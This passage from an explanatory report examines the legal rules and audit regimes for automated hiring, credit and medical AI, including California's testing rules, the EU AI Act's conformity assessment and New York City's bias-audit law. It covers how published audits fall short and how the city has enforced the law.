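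In the meantime, a lender's legal risk depends on the product. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, so a mortgage model that disadvantages Black applicants can still lead to a federal disparate-impact claim. A credit card model with the same effect would not lead to such a claim under the CFPB's reading, though state law may still forbid it. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact in lending.

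Lenders must still avoid intentional discrimination and give rejected applicants specific reasons. A lender whose model lists "other" as the reason for denial more often in Hispanic neighbourhoods, as happened in the mortgage experiment described earlier, could face legal problems under the duty to give reasons even if denial rates were equal.

### California treats testing as evidence

California's Civil Rights Council amended the state's employment discrimination rules in October 2025 to cover automated decision systems. These employment rules are separate from the rules on "significant decisions" described earlier. Under the amended rules, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and what the company did about it.

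Suppose an employer tests a hiring tool on last autumn's applicants, finds an impact ratio of 0.76 and switches to a version with a ratio of 0.82. It can show a court a recent test and a sensible response. If another employer gets the same result but keeps using the tool unchanged, the test may hurt its case more than it helps. An employer that never tested can't assume this won't affect its case, because the other side can point to the lack of testing.

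This is a better incentive than a safe harbour based on the NIST framework, because a company gets credit for the quality of its work and has a reason to act on bad results. But the rules set no minimum sample or acceptable gap, so a company can't know in advance how much credit its testing will earn. If Lin's June ruling stands, California's approach could influence vendors well beyond the state, because many of them have their headquarters there.

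### Reliability in federal agencies and banks

Discrimination law requires an employer to justify a hiring tool only if the tool disadvantages a protected group, so an employer can generally use a tool that doesn't work if it performs equally badly for everyone. Reliability requirements come mainly from rules for particular sectors.

Federal agencies face one of the broadest sets of requirements. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to govern agencies' "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to jobs and credit. An agency must test such a system under conditions that reflect its real purpose before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The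 memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using systems that fell short, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

These practices resemble those in the NIST framework, but an agency can't decline them the way a private company can decline the framework's. The agency still decides how accurate a system must be, as users of the framework do. The memorandum replaced a 2024 version that also separately required agencies to look for disparities between groups and reduce them. A rejected applicant generally can't sue to enforce an internal instruction of this kind, and the White House can replace it without asking Congress.

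Banks have worked under supervisors' expectations for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. The agencies expected banks to have each model validated by people independent of its developers, who would check its theory and data, monitor its use and compare its predictions with outcomes. If a credit model predicted that 4% of borrowers would default and 7% did, the reviewers would need to find out why and have enough authority to get the model changed.

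Such guidance is not law. Under rules the banking agencies adopted in 2021, examiners can't penalise a bank merely for departing from it. But they can act if poor models make the bank unsafe, so banks had good reason to take SR 11-7 seriously. Supervisors can revise guidance without new legislation, so a bank needs to check which version its supervisor applies.

Outside these sectors, a court may first consider an AI system's reliability after someone has been hurt. Suppose a patient sues a hospital for negligence because its sepsis model missed her infection and staff relied on it. Her lawyers could cite NIST's advice to test a system in conditions like those in which it will be used, as evidence of what a careful hospital would do. If the hospital had followed that advice, it could cite it in its defense.

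Whether a defendant followed a voluntary framework would not decide a negligence case by itself. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few other tug owners supplied them. By the same reasoning, a hospital could lose for failing to test its AI sepsis model on its own patients, even if no other hospital did so. A hospital that had followed the NIST framework would still have to persuade the jury that its testing was good enough.

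## Who checks that a system meets the requirements, and how well do the checks work?

Under the EU AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will check for themselves whether their systems meet the requirements. A hiring tool, for example, can go on sale without outside approval. New York City has required independent bias audits of hiring tools since 2023, but researchers have found few published audits, and those leave out much of what could go wrong. The value of an outside check depends largely on what the checker can see and who chooses and pays the checker.

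### Six kinds of check

| Check | What the checker sees | Who pays | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own assessment | The model, the data and every failed test | The provider | The provider believes the system meets the requirements |
| Assessment by an outside body | The technical file and, if necessary, the data and the model | The provider | The body found the file and the provider's procedures acceptable |
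| Certification of a management system | Policies, staff interviews and a sample of records | The organisation that wants the certificate | The organisation had suitable procedures and followed them in the sampled cases |
| Commissioned bias audit | Mostly the data that the employer or vendor hands over | The employer or vendor | Someone calculated the required ratios, which may be good or bad |
| Inspection by a public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | Mainly taxpayers | The authority found no breach in what it examined |
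| Test by researchers or journalists | Usually only the system's outputs | Universities, charities or news organisations | That particular test found no problem |

The provider knows the system best but also has the strongest reason to approve it. Researchers and journalists have less reason to be lenient, but they often can't get the data. Global Witness was able to use Facebook's own figures in its complaints about job adverts, but employers rarely give outsiders a list of applicants and their scores.

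### Conformity assessment in the EU

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows, before sale, that its system meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries it out.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, including recruitment and credit | The provider |
| Biometric systems (which identify or categorise people by traits such as their faces), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or an outside body, as the provider prefers |
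| Other high-risk biometric systems | An outside body |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The body that assesses the product |

The Act calls the provider's own assessment "internal control". The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. It also checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and keeps the file for ten years. If it later modifies the AI system substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

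Under self-assessment, one employee could write that a 12-point gap in the invented hiring tool's selection rates is acceptable, and a colleague could agree. In *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for Equinet's members, Mittelstadt (2024) calls self-assessment a weaker form of oversight than external assessment.

A national authority approves the outside assessors, which are called notified bodies. A notified body assessing a biometric system reviews the provider's procedures and technical file. It can examine the training and test data, and it runs its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can demand access to the trained model only as a last resort. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, which must be independent and can't also work as the provider's consultant.

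A company selling a sepsis warning model in Europe would normally need a notified body to assess it, because the model would count as a medical device, but a company selling a CV ranker would not. The legislators explained in a recital to the 2024 Act that they limited outside assessment of other systems, at least at first, because professional certifiers' experience was in product safety. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to recruitment systems without a new Act.

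### What a certificate proves

Before issuing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certifier typically reads the organisation's policies, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether they follow those policies. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. At the hiring tool's provider, the certifier might ask for the tool's impact assessment and confirm that the responsible manager had signed it, but wouldn't have to run any CVs through the tool.

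A review of a company's procedures can miss faults in its products, as happened with the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, acting as a notified body, had approved the company's quality system, but in 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company was filling implants with industrial silicone. In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits or examine devices, though they had to act on evidence of a problem. The EU has since required unannounced visits to makers of medical devices.

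The provider of a hiring tool is more likely to leave a test with embarrassing results out of the file than to commit deliberate fraud. The certifier would then have no way of knowing that anyone ran the test.

### What authorities can do

Because providers assess themselves before sale, public authorities are the main outside check on hiring tools in the EU. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can demand a hiring tool's documentation and its training and test data. If those don't show whether the tool complies, the authorities can ask for the source code. They can order the provider to correct the tool or withdraw it. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is whichever is lower. Anyone, including a rejected applicant, can complain to these authorities.

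Article 77 gives equality bodies separate rights. In the 2024 text that Mittelstadt describes, they can request any documentation the Act requires if they need it for their work. If the documentation isn't enough to tell whether a system discriminates, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. The Commission later proposed that requests for documents also go through that authority. Under either version, an equality body helping a rejected applicant could see the selection rates of 50% and 38%, which the applicant couldn't obtain herself under the Act.

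These rights belong only to bodies that their governments have named. Ireland, for example, has named nine.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up their market surveillance authorities, but this work is behind schedule. The European Union acknowledged that the delays which helped to postpone the high-risk duties also affected national arrangements for conformity assessment. No authority can inspect a hiring tool against those duties until they start to apply. The best evidence of how a regulator handles this kind of work comes from New York.

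### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated decision tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results on their websites and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

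The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The summary must also give the number of people whose sex or ethnic group is unknown.

The city sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to act on a low one, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. One of the city's example audits includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, because 3 of 12 scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men.

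The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. It also doesn't have to measure error rates or check whether high scorers perform well in the job, so a tool that picked people at random would do very well in the audit. The auditor can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs the tool's score and a recruiter's rating equally could therefore avoid the audit, even though another employer might need one for the same tool.

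### Why did so few employers publish an audit?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 391 were 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, and 14 of those (about 5%) had posted an audit.

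It is tempting to conclude that the other 95% broke the law, but an employer may have posted nothing for several reasons:

- It doesn't use such a tool, or uses one but has decided that the law doesn't cover it.
- It doesn't know about the law, or hasn't yet found an auditor.
- It has an audit but has kept it private on legal advice.
- It posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look.

An outsider can't tell which reason applies, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city.

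The 26 replies suggest that many employers had decided they were exempt, though the sample is small and self-selected. There is also some evidence that employers hide bad results. Several audit firms told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish a low ratio. Publishing it gives potential claimants evidence they would otherwise struggle to get, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the maximum fine for using a tool unlawfully every day for a year, which is roughly $547,500.

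The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so posting rates may differ for other jobs, such as warehouse work. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer and also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, they spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. This produced 44 reports from 31 organisations, and audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

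### What the published audits contain

The 44 reports contained 116 audits, because some covered several tools or jobs. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* reported that only nine of 386 ratios were that low, but this is a share of ratios rather than audits. A full New York audit has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for ethnic groups and 14 for combinations of the two). If low ratios occurred at random at a rate of 9 in 386, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one. The 44 reports are also a larger and later sample, which may explain the gap between 42% and 53%.

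Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or ethnic group of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question:

people selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (people selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

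Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. If the missing people are instead divided among the groups like everyone else, the share falls to 28%.

Some audits also had little connection with the employer that published them. The city lets an employer use data pooled from several employers if it contributes its own data, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much came from the employer itself. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to contain results from the same analyses.

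Other audits used test data, which the city allows if an employer has too few real results. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. With enough applicants, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1, whatever the real tool does.

### How the hiring tool could pass and still fail

Suppose groups A and B are ethnic groups, and the provider sells a version of the hiring tool that ranks applicants by score and lets each employer choose the cut-off. One employer interviews the 452 applicants with the highest scores, 300 from group A and 152 from group B. The impact ratio depends on what the auditor counts.

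| What the auditor counts | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone this employer interviews | 300 of 600 (50%) | 152 of 400 (38%) | 0.76 |
| The same, but 40 rejected people from group B didn't state their ethnic group | 300 of 600 (50%) | 152 of 360 (42%) | 0.84 |
| Everyone who scores above the median | 318 of 600 (53%) | 182 of 400 (45.5%) | 0.86 |
| This employer's results pooled with those of other employers | 1,500 of 3,000 (50%) | 912 of 2,000 (45.6%) | 0.91 |

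An auditor could publish any of the last three ratios without breaking the city's rules, depending on the data and on whether the auditor treats the tool as selecting or scoring. A reader who uses 0.8 as a pass mark would see no problem.

An audit based on the median can also miss a disparity at a stricter cut-off. If another employer with the same applicants interviewed only the top 100, and 78 of them came from group A, the selection rates would be 13% and 5.5%. The ratio would be 0.42, but the audit would still show 0.86.

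With 40 people missing from the data, the formula above gives a range of 0.76 to 0.96 for group B's ratio. An auditor that published this range would at least warn readers that the true ratio might be below 0.8.

If group B consisted of older applicants or disabled people, the audit wouldn't have to mention the gap at all.

### Can auditors be independent?

New York's rules bar an auditor from working for the employer or the vendor, helping to build the tool, or having a financial interest in either company. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. An auditor known for publishing low ratios may struggle to attract clients.

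Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the first months of the law. Some auditors thought they should only measure and report. Others also sold advice on fixing the problems they found. This makes the audit more useful, but the auditors may end up judging their own recommendations the next year. American law restricts financial auditors from combining these roles. Some early audits described as independent were done by another department of the employer's own company.

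Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data, and vendors cited trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results". Some auditors guessed people's ethnic groups from their names, although the city forbids this. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women.

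Even the prescribed calculation is disputed. The auditor compares each group with whichever group did best, instead of choosing a comparison group beforehand. This exaggerates chance differences, especially if the best group is small, like the 16 Hispanic men in the city's example. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list impact ratios among the parts of the law that need attention, along with data reliability and the range of groups covered. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits.

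The audits had some benefits. A few auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had begun to document their AI systems and discuss them more widely among staff. But nobody has shown that the law reduced discrimination, and it would be hard to find out with so few published audits.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints but received very few. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

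Better call handling would solve only part of this problem. The city asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant can't provide if her employer never told her about it.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. Researchers already knew that all 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that had published none.

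Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, get technical help and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to look for violations beyond complaints or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. It said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. The first argument is weak, because a department that mostly waits for complaints wouldn't see much non-compliance. The second is more convincing, since Gerstein and Solomon (2026), in *Making Government Work by Expanding Capacity*, also describe chronic shortages there. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect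 stricter enforcement.)

The department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. But most of the department's initiatives that the law firm highlights concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, so it isn't clear how much of the new resources will go to checking bias audits.

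The city also has trouble tracking its own AI. City & State (2026) reported in August that the Comptroller had examined this in another audit, and that the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use.

### Should providers check themselves?

There is a reasonable case for self-assessment. The provider of the hiring tool already has the model, the test data and the staff who understand them, while New York's auditors often struggled to get the data at all. The provider can also test more often. If it updates the tool every month, a yearly audit covers one version out of twelve. Small firms may not be able to afford outside assessment. If every Annex III system needed it, providers might also wait a long time for an assessor, since the EU is late in setting up even the limited outside assessment it has planned.

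The case against self-assessment is that the provider profits from a favourable result. It chooses the metric and the limit, and it may make mistakes that no sceptical reader ever sees. Epic reported much better performance for its first sepsis model than independent researchers later found, and hospitals had been using the model for years by then. New York's experience also suggests that companies tend to favour themselves when they decide whether a law applies to them.

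But hiring an outsider doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays that outsider. The best evidence comes from pollution control. Duflo and colleagues (2013), whose work *Null Compliance* cites, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and their factories then reduced their pollution.

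The arrangement may not have the same effect on AI audits, because a second person can repeat a pollution reading and compare it with a legal limit, while New York sets no limit for impact ratios. Still, the city could copy much of it by charging employers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and rechecking a sample of their calculations. As a cheaper first step, Gerchick and colleagues recommend making employers send every audit to the city for a public archive. Researchers could then find the audits without searching hundreds of websites, and employers couldn't quietly replace an old one.

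The EU equivalent would be for authorities to reopen some providers' files at random instead of waiting for complaints. If an authority examined 5% of files each year, a provider would have about a 23% chance of at least one inspection in five years. That chance could deter a provider from leaving an unfavourable test result out of its file if the likely fine were large enough. Inspectors would need to rerun some tests, because they couldn't tell from the file alone what was missing.
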